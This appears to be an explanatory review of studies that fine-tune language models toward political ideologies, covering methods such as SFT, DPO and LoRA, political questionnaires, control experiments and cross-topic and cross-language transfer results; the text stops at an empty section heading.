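# Measuring whether fine-tuned language models express a target ideology consistently across tasks

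## What is measured when a model is trained towards an ideology

A large language model produces text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then adjust how it responds to users. Anyone with access to the finished model can adjust it again, and since 2024 several research groups have done this with political material. They train the model on anything from about a hundred to tens of thousands of answers that favour one side, then look at what changes. Answers to questions like the training questions do change, often by a lot, but the effect on other tasks is less clear. A model that now gives conservative answers to survey questions may or may not back conservative bills in a simulated vote, or slant a summary without being asked to.

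### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset to change how it responds. The model before fine-tuning is the starting model, which many papers call the base or vanilla model. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate about 6,000 opinion questions on six American political topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. One question is whether people should need a licence to buy any firearm, as they do to drive. The left-leaning answer supports the licence as a sensible safety measure. The right-leaning answer opposes it, appeals to the Second Amendment and recommends enforcing existing laws.

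Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only one of those two answers. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each token of the chosen answer to the question becomes more probable. To move a model to the right, Chen and colleagues trained it only on the right-leaning answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler way to train on human preferences, and it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Take a question with preferred answer $a$ and rejected answer $b$. Let $r(a)$ be the probability of $a$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy (normally the starting model), and let $r(b)$ be the same ratio for $b$. The loss that training minimises, which *A Survey of Direct Preference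 Optimization* (2025) derives step by step, is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(a) - \log r(b)]\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the procedure ties the model to the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between the answers widens. Only the gap counts, so the loss can fall because the rejected answer has become rarer, even if the preferred one has not become more common. A model could in this way learn to avoid one side's answer on gun licences without learning to write the other side's. *PoliTune* (2024), an early attempt to align models with a chosen ideology, recommends DPO for a practical reason: it helps to preserve the quality of the model's output during training.

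Either method can update every parameter, which is full fine-tuning, or only a small add-on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual add-on, the low-rank adapter. This technique freezes a matrix of original parameters $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin matrices share an inner dimension of 10, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Subtracting $BA$ restores the starting model, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy. Although this kind of training adjusts few parameters, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports significant changes in questionnaire scores after it.

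### The same position in different kinds of work

A stance is the side a single response takes on a single issue, such as for or against gun licences. The topic is the wider subject, here guns. An ideology is a pattern of stances across topics, regular enough that someone who knows your view on gun licences can guess your view on taxes with some success. Ceron and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on the reliability of political worldviews in language models, use a stricter standard that requires both agreement across policy areas and stability when the prompt is reworded. The target ideology is the position the experimenters want the training to instil.

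A task is the kind of work a user gives the model. A lean towards gun rights, for example, would look different from task to task, as in these invented cases.

| Task | What the model receives | How the lean would show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | A question on gun licences, with the options yes, no and unsure | It picks "no" |
| Ranking | Five politicians' statements on background checks, to order by agreement | Statements against new checks come first |
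| Vote | The text of a bill to ban a class of rifles | It declines to co-sponsor the bill |
| Summary | A news report on a shooting and the debate that followed | Gun owners' arguments take up more room than they did in the report |
| Advice | A message from someone who worries about break-ins | Buying a gun comes early in the list, and safe storage comes late or not at all |

A stance is elicited in the first three tasks, where the prompt calls for a political judgement, and unelicited in the last two, where it does not. Unelicited stances are harder to score. A summary that gives gun owners more space could just be a bad summary, so one such text doesn't prove anything about the model.

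Topic transfer is a shift that appears on subjects absent from the training data while the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to detect it. Before training a model on one of six topics, they filtered out the questions that also touched any of the other five, and afterwards they asked the model about all six. Only the subject varied, since the model always answered an opinion question with a short opinion, which the same judge labelled. The training might therefore have taught only a narrow habit, such as writing like a conservative commentator whenever a user asks for a view. That habit would show up on every topic without changing how the model writes summaries or gives advice.

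Task transfer is a shift that appears in a kind of task absent from the training data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* changed the task by training models on classification, conversation, question answering or summarisation and then testing them with questionnaires. Ideally, an experiment would vary both topic and task. After training a model on survey answers about guns, it would test summaries about guns, survey answers about taxes, and summaries about taxes, since a model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

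*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that models will not express an ideology consistently across tasks. The study gave 26 off-the-shelf models three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. The same models then labelled the slant of 1,063 news articles. Their questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their labelling errors. The p-value was 0.855 for economic position and errors on right-leaning articles, and the lowest for any predictor was 0.066. This null result is limited evidence, because the experiment involved no political fine-tuning, 96.3% of the models fell in the same left-libertarian quadrant, which leaves little variation to predict from, and recognising slant in an article is different from having a slant.

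A model may also show no shift because it can't do the task well. Some small models are bad at reading legislation, and a model that votes more or less at random will show no ideology in its votes, whatever effect its training had. This is one reason to check general ability alongside political scores.

### Three senses of "consistent"

Cross-task consistency is the degree to which a model's shift has the same direction and comparable size on different tasks. The direction requirement is easier to meet, since a model that moves rightwards in its survey answers, rankings, votes, summaries and advice meets it however small some of the movements are. Moving in the same direction on all five tasks is only moderate evidence, because if the results drifted independently and at random, all five would move rightwards about 3% of the time.

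Checking whether shifts are of comparable size also requires a common scale. Chen and colleagues' score can shift by at most 2 points in either direction. Online political questionnaires report positions from −10 to 10 or from −100 to 100, and a voting test may yield a percentage of bills. A shift of 0.4 on Chen and colleagues' score and a shift of 4 on a questionnaire could be equally large or very different. To compare them, a researcher has to convert both into shared units, for instance by dividing each shift by the usual spread of scores on that test.

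The third sense concerns how a model behaves when the prompt does not ask about politics. A model may shift strongly and evenly towards the ideology on every test that asks for political views, yet behave exactly like the starting model when a user wants help with a family quarrel. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to match the opinions of Democrats, Republicans and other groups, then gave them posts about personal conflicts with no group label attached. Three human annotators checked 120 of the posts and could infer the writer's politics from only one.

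Another design uses political prompts without asking for the model's own view. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and requests both a positive and a negative case for each. The model shows bias if it uses warmer language or gives more substantial help for one member of the pair. "Consistency" in the title means equal treatment of the two sides. A model with a strong slant that is consistent in the sense used for fine-tuning experiments would tend to do badly on this test.

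### Starting model, prompted baseline, fine-tuned model

The basic measurement is a subtraction. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, define the shift on a prompt $p$ along a political dimension $k$ in this way, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{shift}_k(p) = F_k(p) - S_k(p)$$

where $F_k(p)$ is the fine-tuned model's average score over repeated responses to the prompt and $S_k(p)$ is the starting model's. The averaging matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

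The starting model's score has to be subtracted from the trained model's because starting models are not neutral. Chen and colleagues score a model by the share of right-leaning responses minus the share of left-leaning ones. After they trained Llama-2-7B on right-leaning answers about crime and guns, 88.3% of its answers on that topic leaned right and 2.3% leaned left, a score of +0.86. On gender and sexuality the same model scored about −0.35. The starting model also leaned left on that topic, so whether the training transferred can be judged only by comparing the two scores. A model that starts far to the left can shift a long way right and still score near zero.

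Subtracting the starting model's results from the fine-tuned model's gives the whole effect of training, including side effects that any fine-tuning might have, so careful experiments include controls. Some researchers train a second model on similar material that is unpolitical or balanced. Graham and colleagues also asked their models questions that should have no political answer, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If those answers change as much as the answers about crime, the training has changed something more general than politics.

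The prompted baseline is the starting model, without further training, given an instruction to take the target position or examples of that position. Its distance from the starting model measures how much a few lines of text can draw out of the model's existing associations. The distance from the prompted baseline to the fine-tuned model is what training adds, which Graham and colleagues call amplification. Their baseline prompt contains five question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the training set, and they repeat the draw five times so that the result does not depend on a single selection.

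How much that last contrast isolates depends on how good the prompt is, since a fine-tuned model that beats a weak prompt may still lose to a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues give their prompted model a single line that names a group, while the trained versions learn from thousands of preference pairs, so they treat the prompted result as a minimum baseline and not as a serious alternative. Their line also describes the *user* as a member of the group, whereas a prompt such as "argue as a Republican would" tells the model to answer as one.

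*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) also tests the fine-tuned model with the political label back in its prompt. If the label changes the model's responses only a little, training has already produced most of the effect the label could have, but if it changes them a lot, the model still expresses part of the ideology only when prompted to.

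### Four ways to score a response

Forced choice is the simplest method. The model must pick A or B, or one of the options on a questionnaire, and a program reads the answer. Graham and colleagues used it to repeat their main test without a judge. However, the format can affect the answer. Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that small rewordings, or a demand to choose an option, can change a model's position on the Political Compass Test. Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten prompt variants on seven models and found a much smaller effect. On the axes they report, differences between models explained at least 90% of the variance, and the prompt explained under 2%. But they compared unrelated models from several companies. A mild fine-tuning may change a model far less than those models differ from each other, so a wording effect that is small in their comparison could still be larger than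 the effect of the fine-tuning.

Option probabilities measure a model's stance without requiring it to write an answer. Researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each candidate reply and treat the most probable one as its preferred stance. Zhao and colleagues average over the tokens of each reply so that short replies are not favored for their length. The method involves no random sampling and works even when a model would refuse to answer. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also measures a preference among texts from another source (another language model, in this experiment), which may not resemble anything the tested model would write.

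An LLM judge is a second language model that reads a response and scores its political lean. It can score essays, summaries and advice, and can process thousands of responses at low cost. The judge's own politics may bias its scores, which Graham and colleagues list as a limitation. Subtracting the starting model's score removes a lean that affects all responses equally, but it does not correct for a judge that reacts to style, for instance by marking any mention of free markets as right-wing whatever the argument. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three human annotators and two other language models and found high agreement.

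Judges are also noisy. Zhao and colleagues had their judge score 600 fixed responses five times, on five-point scales for how a reply treats the user. Scores for the same response typically varied by about half a point, but the difference between Democrat-trained and Republican-trained models stayed positive in every pass. A judge's average scores are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

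Comparison with human records tests whether the model does what real people on the target side did. Zhao and colleagues count how often a model's preferred stance is the most common answer among the group's survey respondents. Paschalides and colleagues compare simulated co-sponsorship of bills with the records of members of Congress. Unlike the other methods, this one uses a standard that does not come from language models. Researchers still need one of the other methods to extract the model's stance, and Zhao and colleagues use option probabilities. However, while records exist for surveys and votes, few exist for tasks such as giving advice. A group's most common answer also leaves out the members who disagreed.

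### One axis, and mostly an American one

Most of these scores place a model on a single left-right axis. Someone who favours gun rights and high taxes, or drug legalisation and low taxes, can therefore get the same score as a centrist. Adding a second axis does not fully solve the problem. Sakhawat and colleagues compared questionnaires across their models and found that economic scores had correlations above 0.9. The social axis of the Political Compass Test, which is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's measure of authority, but a fairly strong one (0.72) with its measure of cultural progressivism. Two experiments that both report a "social" shift may therefore have measured different things.

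Another objection, from Paschalides and colleagues, is that the two-sided scheme merges people who share a direction but disagree about how far and how fast to go, such as those who would ban fossil fuels now and those who would phase them out over a decade. They use five positions instead, from progressive left to conservative right, which allow finer distinctions but still lie on a single dimension.

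The field focuses on American politics largely because of the available data. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues assembled in 2023 from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, contains some 1,500 survey questions with respondents' answers and party leanings. Chen and colleagues drew their seed questions from it, and Zhao and colleagues drew their training pairs. Congress also supplies bills and voting records in machine-readable form. Some studies look beyond the United States, such as Chalkidis and Brandl's 2024 work with debates in the European Parliament, which has several parties rather than two.

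American political categories leave some people out even in the United States. Zhao and colleagues assign independents to the party they lean towards and drop respondents who lean towards neither. In other countries the categories may not fit at all. The right-leaning answer on gun licences rests on a constitutional clause with few equivalents abroad, and in many countries the main parties are not divided over whether gun owners should need a licence. A model that has shifted rightwards on American questions might score quite differently on a German or an Indian questionnaire, and experiments that use only American material would not show this.

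## Political questionnaires before and after fine-tuning

The oldest and still most common way to check whether training has changed a model's politics is to give the model an online political questionnaire before and after training. This is easy to run and produces scores that are easy to plot. Paschalides and colleagues, among others, kept a questionnaire as one of several tests. It is harder to tell whether a changed score means that the model has acquired an ideology, and work since 2024 has made that inference look weaker.

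### How 62 answers become two coordinates

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements on subjects from the economy to religion and sex. The respondent chooses among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Nearly every answer adds points to either the economic or the social score. Both scores run from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

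The test's operators do not publish the scoring rule. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, print a set of weights that they take from Motoki and colleagues' earlier work on political bias. In this set, 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. For "the freer the market, the freer the people", strong disagreement earns −8 points, disagreement −6, agreement 0 and strong agreement 2. If $E$ and $S$ are the point totals on the two axes, the coordinates are

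$$x = \frac{E}{8} + 0.38, \qquad y = \frac{S}{19.5} + 2.41$$

Switching that single answer from "disagree" to "agree" therefore moves a respondent 0.75 points to the right.

Even a respondent who ignores the content of the statements gets a position from the weights. Ticking "agree" on all 62 statements gives 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social one, while ticking "disagree" on all of them gives about −0.25 and −2.41. The economic statements nearly cancel out, but agreement is the authoritarian answer to 31 of the 43 social ones. Training that merely makes a model more inclined to agree will therefore make it look more authoritarian, by as much as 4.8 points, whatever the training text said about politics. This is a realistic worry, since *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 appeared substantially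 more centrist once the researchers had negated the statements.

8 Values, another online test, reports four percentages instead of two coordinates. They measure equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. A model with 86% for equality has 14% for markets.

### Early experiments with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They used six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. The "centre" Reddit collection came from forums that were not about politics. All six collections were ordinary text with no questions and answers, so nothing in this training resembled the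 questionnaire.

Neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 could select a questionnaire answer directly, so Feng and colleagues used a different method for each. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ... with this statement", and they compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, and a separate program classified it as agreement or disagreement. In a check on 110 replies, the program correctly classified 97% of those with a clear stance.

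Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and liberal side, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text, but most shifts were far smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64, and Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's initial leaning is hard to alter. Always agreeing and always disagreeing produce social scores 4.8 points apart, so a general change in how readily RoBERTa filled the blank with "agree" could explain a good part of the six-point fall.

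In the same experiment, Feng and colleagues also went beyond questionnaires by training RoBERTa and its four left- and right-leaning versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using identical data and settings for all five. Overall performance stayed about the same, but the versions differed significantly in how they handled hate speech aimed at different identity groups and claims from different partisan sources. This is unelicited task transfer, since labelling a post as hateful does not call for a political opinion. It is an unusual case, though, because the models went through a second round of training after the partisan text and before the test.

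A year later, Rozado (2024) did something similar with chat models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages from left-leaning magazines and books, and RightWingGPT on 31,848 right-leaning passages. He also trained DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to fall between them. On four questionnaires, the first two models moved in their intended directions, and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre on average. In the same year, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used preference pairs in English to train left and right versions of their models for *PoliTune*.

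### Forced answers and open ones

A questionnaire only works if the respondent picks an option, and many models don't. As of February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model, 10 of which used prompts that pushed the model to choose. They gave ten models the test's 62 statements and four answer options without pushing them to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. Two versions of Mistral gave valid answers most often, to 75.8% and 71.0% of the statements.

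Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it set out arguments on both sides. Only 6 were refusals. Presenting both sides of the abortion debate is a good response, but the test cannot score it.

Compliance also depended on the kind of pressure in the prompt. The Llama-2 models followed a plain instruction to give only the label, but stopped doing so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose a job. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the four forcing prompts.

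Röttger and colleagues then varied only the opening question for the two most compliant models, Mistral and GPT-3.5. When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" a statement instead of for its "perspective", its position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). GPT-3.5 also moved roughly three points, and it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across the ten wordings. Both shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020, but both models always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. When the researchers dropped the options and asked for open-ended responses, the answers changed again.

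Prompts that force a choice make a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. The starting model may pick an option only because the prompt requires one. Training on one-sided answers teaches a model to take sides, so the fine-tuned version may pick an option even when the prompt doesn't require it. The difference between the two scores then combines a change of position with a change in how readily the model states one.

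*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test because its fixed format allows consistent comparison on a large scale, and because Rozado found that models lean the same way on a variety of questionnaires. The paper limits its claims to positions on the test and doesn't extend them to free political reasoning. The defence seems fair within that limit. Agreement between questionnaires can't support much broader claims, because most of the others share the closed format and might share its faults.

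### When film reviews and mathematics move the score

All these experiments assume that training on non-political text would have left a model's score roughly unchanged. Kamal and colleagues tested this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They trained four open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Gemma-3-4B) on eight datasets, one at a time, with a control and a political dataset for each of four tasks.

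| Training task | Control data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General dialogues | American voters' exchanges with language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

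Including the starting models, there were 36 models. Kamal and colleagues gave each one the Political Compass Test under ten wordings of the prompt and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The full design called for 2,880 tests. They discarded the tests in which a fine-tuned model could not answer every statement, which left 2,693.

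A two-way ANOVA (analysis of variance) divided the variation in scores into parts associated with the prompt's wording, with whether the model was fine-tuned, and with the combination of the two. $F$ is the ratio of each part to the leftover variation, and a large $F$ means that the factor explains far more variation than chance would. Fine-tuning had a significant effect on both axes for every model except Falcon, whose economic score did not change significantly ($p = 0.88$). For Mistral's economic score, $F$ was 221 for fine-tuning and 11 for the prompt. The combination mattered for Gemma and Mistral, so the effect of fine-tuning on their scores depended on the prompt's wording.

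Surprisingly, Kamal and colleagues found that control data shifted scores about as often as political data. By the paper's summary, control data moved scores significantly away from the starting model in 26 of 32 comparisons, counting both axes, and political data did so in 24 of 32. Some of the control effects were large. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while political news moved it by 2.4. On 8 Values, mathematics problems changed Mistral's equality score by 20.6 percentage points, while political questions and answers changed it by 4.7.

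Kamal and colleagues conclude that scores change regardless of content, and that this casts doubt on the tests as measures of bias, since people do not change their political answers after reading mathematical formulae. Their first claim is too strong, because they count how often a score moved but not in which direction or how far. The paper's own comparisons of averages show that the choice of data made a difference. On the social axis, the control and political versions differed significantly ($p < 0.01$) in at least 12 of the 16 pairs. Llama-3's social score moved 0.77 points one way after fine-tuning on general dialogues and 1.48 points the other way after fine-tuning on political ones.

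It is unclear whether the political content made the difference, because each task has only one dataset of each kind, and film reviews and news articles also differ in length, vocabulary and the labels the model learns to produce. The very small p-values also overstate the evidence somewhat. The generation settings hardly affected the scores, so eight tests that differ only in those settings provide little more information than one. Kamal and colleagues normally trained each model once per dataset. They repeated one dataset with three random seeds but reported only summary quality for that check, so we don't know how much questionnaire scores vary between training runs.

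A follow-up in the same paper suggests that some of the movement has no political meaning. Kamal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a smaller Llama model, once at full numerical precision and once in a compressed version. After both versions were trained on the same film reviews, the full version's social score moved 4.1 points in one direction and the compressed version's moved 3.8 points in the other. The content of the reviews is unlikely to explain why one version became more authoritarian and the other more libertarian.

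### What a moved score can still show

A significant change in a questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired an ideology. If non-political training produces such a change about as often as political training does, the change barely helps to tell which kind of training a model received. The size of the change alone does not settle the question either. Mistral's 4.3-point shift after training on text about science was much larger than the average shifts that Feng and colleagues report for partisan news, although the models and scoring methods were different.

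The earlier experimenters do have a good reply. Kamal and colleagues did not try to instil a position. Their news articles came from left, right and centre, and the model learned to tell them apart. The voter conversations were the one political dataset with a known tilt, since they had reduced the voters' support for the right. So the experiment compares political subject matter with other subject matter, whereas Feng and colleagues, Rozado, and Agiza and colleagues compared left-wing text with right-wing text. Suppose any fine-tuning has a general effect $g$ on the score, and one-sided text adds an effect $t$ of its own:

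$$\text{shift}_{\text{left}} = g + t_{\text{left}}, \qquad \text{shift}_{\text{right}} = g + t_{\text{right}}$$

Subtracting one shift from the other removes the general drift, $g$, and leaves $t_{\text{left}} - t_{\text{right}}$. If two versions of the same starting model move apart in the expected directions, general drift, such as that caused by fine-tuning on film reviews, is not enough to explain the difference.

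That argument requires $g$ to be about the same for both versions, which is plausible if the two datasets match in everything except politics. Feng and colleagues used collections of similar size, and Rozado's left and right datasets had 7.6 and 6.8 million tokens, but texts can differ in other ways. If left-wing Reddit users argue more than right-wing ones, or the reverse, one version may learn to disagree more often, which would affect its social score on the questionnaire. Including negated statements would reveal this habit. Training several models on each dataset would show whether the two versions differ more than two models trained on the same data.

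Testing the models on a different task can also strengthen the case. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) asked several models, including a left-wing and a right-wing GPT, to write policy recommendations for the United States, and used GPT-4o mini to label the results as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The recommendations from these two GPTs mostly matched their intended sides. A habit of ticking "agree" could not produce that result, but the request still called for political content and the labels came from a single language model.

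### Training in English, testing in five languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) meets several of these requirements, although its experiment had a different purpose. It tested whether political training in English also changes a model's answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian. A model's opinions might be separate for each language, much as public opinion differs between countries, or shared across all of them.

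Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, instead of the Political Compass Test. The models had to agree or disagree with each statement. Many of the statements are labeled with eight policy issues, such as law and order or the expansion of the welfare state. Every statement appeared in 72 versions, including negated and reversed ones, and the models answered each version 30 times. Only six of the 15 multilingual models gave stable enough answers to pass at least half of the robustness tests on average, so the researchers dropped the other nine.

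They then trained two of the six, Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using DPO with low-rank adapters. They turned sentences from English-language party manifestos into agree-or-disagree questions. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones, and the right-wing version reversed this. Each dataset had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing sentences, so a model could not do well in training by always agreeing. That the adapters worked also counts against Kamal and colleagues' premise that training so few parameters should not change a model's politics.

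On most issues, both models moved in the intended direction. The shift was larger for right-wing training because the starting models already leaned left. Answers in the other four languages moved with the English ones. After training, the languages differed significantly on just one issue, the welfare state, and only in the right-wing version of Llama.

It is well supported that the shift had the same direction in all five languages, but only plausible that it had the same size. Weeber and colleagues plot the sizes of the shifts without tabulating them, and they argue for uniformity mainly from differences that were not statistically significant. The number of statements per issue ranges from 55 on liberal economic policy to 16 on migration, and a test with 16 statements could easily miss a moderate difference between Italian and English. Usable answers also became rarer outside English.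 The share in French was 98.1% for the untrained models and 86.5% for the trained ones, compared with 99.4% and 96.3% in English, although the two sets of models are not the same. If the lost French answers were unlike the rest, the measured French shift is off by an unknown amount.

The manifesto questions and the test questions had the same form, so the results so far show transfer between statements and languages only within one task. To test a different task, Weeber and colleagues had the models write short opinionated statements on choices such as privatisation against public ownership, which Llama-3.1-70B then scored. The ordering carried over, with the left-trained versions writing the most left-leaning statements and the right-trained versions the least. But almost all the versions, including those trained to the right, still wrote statements that leaned left overall. These results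 may overstate the effect, because Weeber and colleagues chose the four policy issues on which training had changed the questionnaire answers most.

Their results for the untrained models seem to conflict with those of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who gave the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test to five models without fine-tuning them. Each model answered neutrally and in five roles from Argentine politics. All the averages stayed on the left-libertarian side in both languages, but GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish. That is 88% of the average distance between the three OpenAI models in English, and it was enough to reverse the order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Qwen moved 0.59 points right, while Mistral showed no detectable change. Qwen moved slightly left when it answered neutrally, so the roles affect these averages.

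Part of the disagreement comes from method. Weeber and colleagues averaged over many wordings and excluded unstable models, and both steps remove differences that a single fixed questionnaire would pick up. They still found significant differences between languages on particular issues for three models, including GPT-3.5. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that the official translations may also differ in more than language.

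The two findings are compatible. A model can score a point further right in Spanish than in English, and English training can then move both scores by the same amount. The difference between languages cancels out if the experimenter tests the model in the same language before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise, the error can be large. In French, GPT-3.5 scored 2.2 points further right and 2.5 points more authoritarian than in English, so comparing scores across those two languages would show a sizeable political shift even without any training.

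## Training on one political topic and testing on others

Political training in English can change a model's answers in other languages and on other subjects. In 2024, Chen and colleagues established the standard method for studying the effect on other subjects, which is to train a model on one of six topics and then test it on all six.

### Building the dataset

To build their dataset, IdeoINST, Chen and colleagues started with Pew survey questions on the six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They gave GPT-4 five questions at a time and had it write 20 more. They discarded new questions worded too similarly to existing ones, and repeated the process until each topic had at least 1,000 questions. The immigration set started with only 37 survey questions, and the gender set with 165.

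GPT-4 had to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, each in under 100 words and without naming its side. On a border wall, for example, the left-leaning answer calls the wall ineffective and recommends dealing with the causes of migration, while the right-leaning one calls it a deterrent that upholds the rule of law. Chen and colleagues published the questions but withheld the answers to prevent anyone from using them to slant a model.

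Many questions belong to more than one topic. For example, the crime set includes a question about whether the justice system treats black and white people equally. A model trained on it would learn about race too, which would spoil a test of transfer from crime to race. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to filter such questions out of the training data.

However, the mixed questions stayed in the tests, so the crime test for a model trained on race still included the question about unequal justice. Some of the shift counted as off-topic is therefore on-topic, but it is unclear how much.

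### The bias score and the grid of shifts

In symbols, with $p$ for the share of responses that GPT-4 gives each label (left, neutral or right), the bias score is

$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}$$

The score runs from −1, when every response leans left, to 1, when every response leans right. On the economy, 83.0% of the starting Llama-2-7B's responses leaned left, 0.1% were neutral and 16.9% leaned right, so its score was 0.169 − 0.830 = −0.66. After training on right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, 10.9% of its responses on the economy leaned left, 19.5% were neutral and 69.7% leaned right, a score of +0.59. The shift was therefore +1.25, out of a largest possible rightward shift of 1.66.

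Repeating this for every pair of topics gives a grid. The grid below shows how Llama-2-7B shifted after right-leaning training, calculated from Chen and colleagues' published label shares. Each row is a separately trained model and each column is a test topic.

| Trained on | Crime | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
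| Economy | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Immigration | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Science | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the effect on the trained topic. The other cells measure transfer between topics. Each row shows how widely the effect of training on one topic spreads, and each column shows how easily training on other topics changes the model's responses on the tested topic.

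### Results for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5

Of the 30 off-diagonal cells, 27 are positive, although one is only 0.01. Training on right-leaning answers about race moved Llama's economic score by 1.34, almost as much as the 1.54 from training on right-leaning answers about the economy. Left-leaning training moved the model left in all 30 off-topic cells, by between 0.1 and 0.8.

GPT-3.5's scores shifted more than Llama's. After training on right-leaning answers about crime, GPT-3.5's science score went from −0.52 to +0.50, while Llama's barely changed.

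The diagonal scores, from training and testing on the same topic, mostly reflect how partisan GPT-4 judged its own training answers to be. They are weak evidence of how firmly the model held its earlier position. Training on right-leaning science answers shifted Llama's science score by only 0.34, but GPT-4 had labelled 63.6% of those answers neutral and only 35.0% right. The answers score +0.34, the same as the model after training on them. On each of the other five topics, the trained model's score is within 0.02 of the score of its training answers.

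Training Llama on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its immigration score by 0.90, but right-leaning answers on the other topics moved that score by only 0.14 on average. Left-leaning answers on those topics moved it by 0.76. Crime and science show a weaker version of the same asymmetry. Immigration, crime and science are the three topics on which the starting model scored close to zero.

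Only 1.9% of the model's initial responses on immigration were neutral, while 50.0% leaned left and 48.1% leaned right, although Chen and colleagues describe its initial view as relatively neutral. After right-leaning training on crime, the neutral share rose to 20.4% and the other two fell by similar amounts. The score stayed the same, so a shift of zero does not rule out a large change in what the model writes.

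Part of the asymmetry may come from the training data, because GPT-4 wrote milder answers for the right than for the left. On every topic except science, it labelled at least 97% of the answers it wrote for the left as left-leaning, but it labelled only 43% of the answers it wrote for the right on gender, and 53% on race, as right-leaning. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 was trained on the same data and its immigration score moved 1.06 points right on average after training on other topics. The resistance seems to be a property of Llama-2-7B rather than of immigration as a topic.

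### Smaller and diluted training sets

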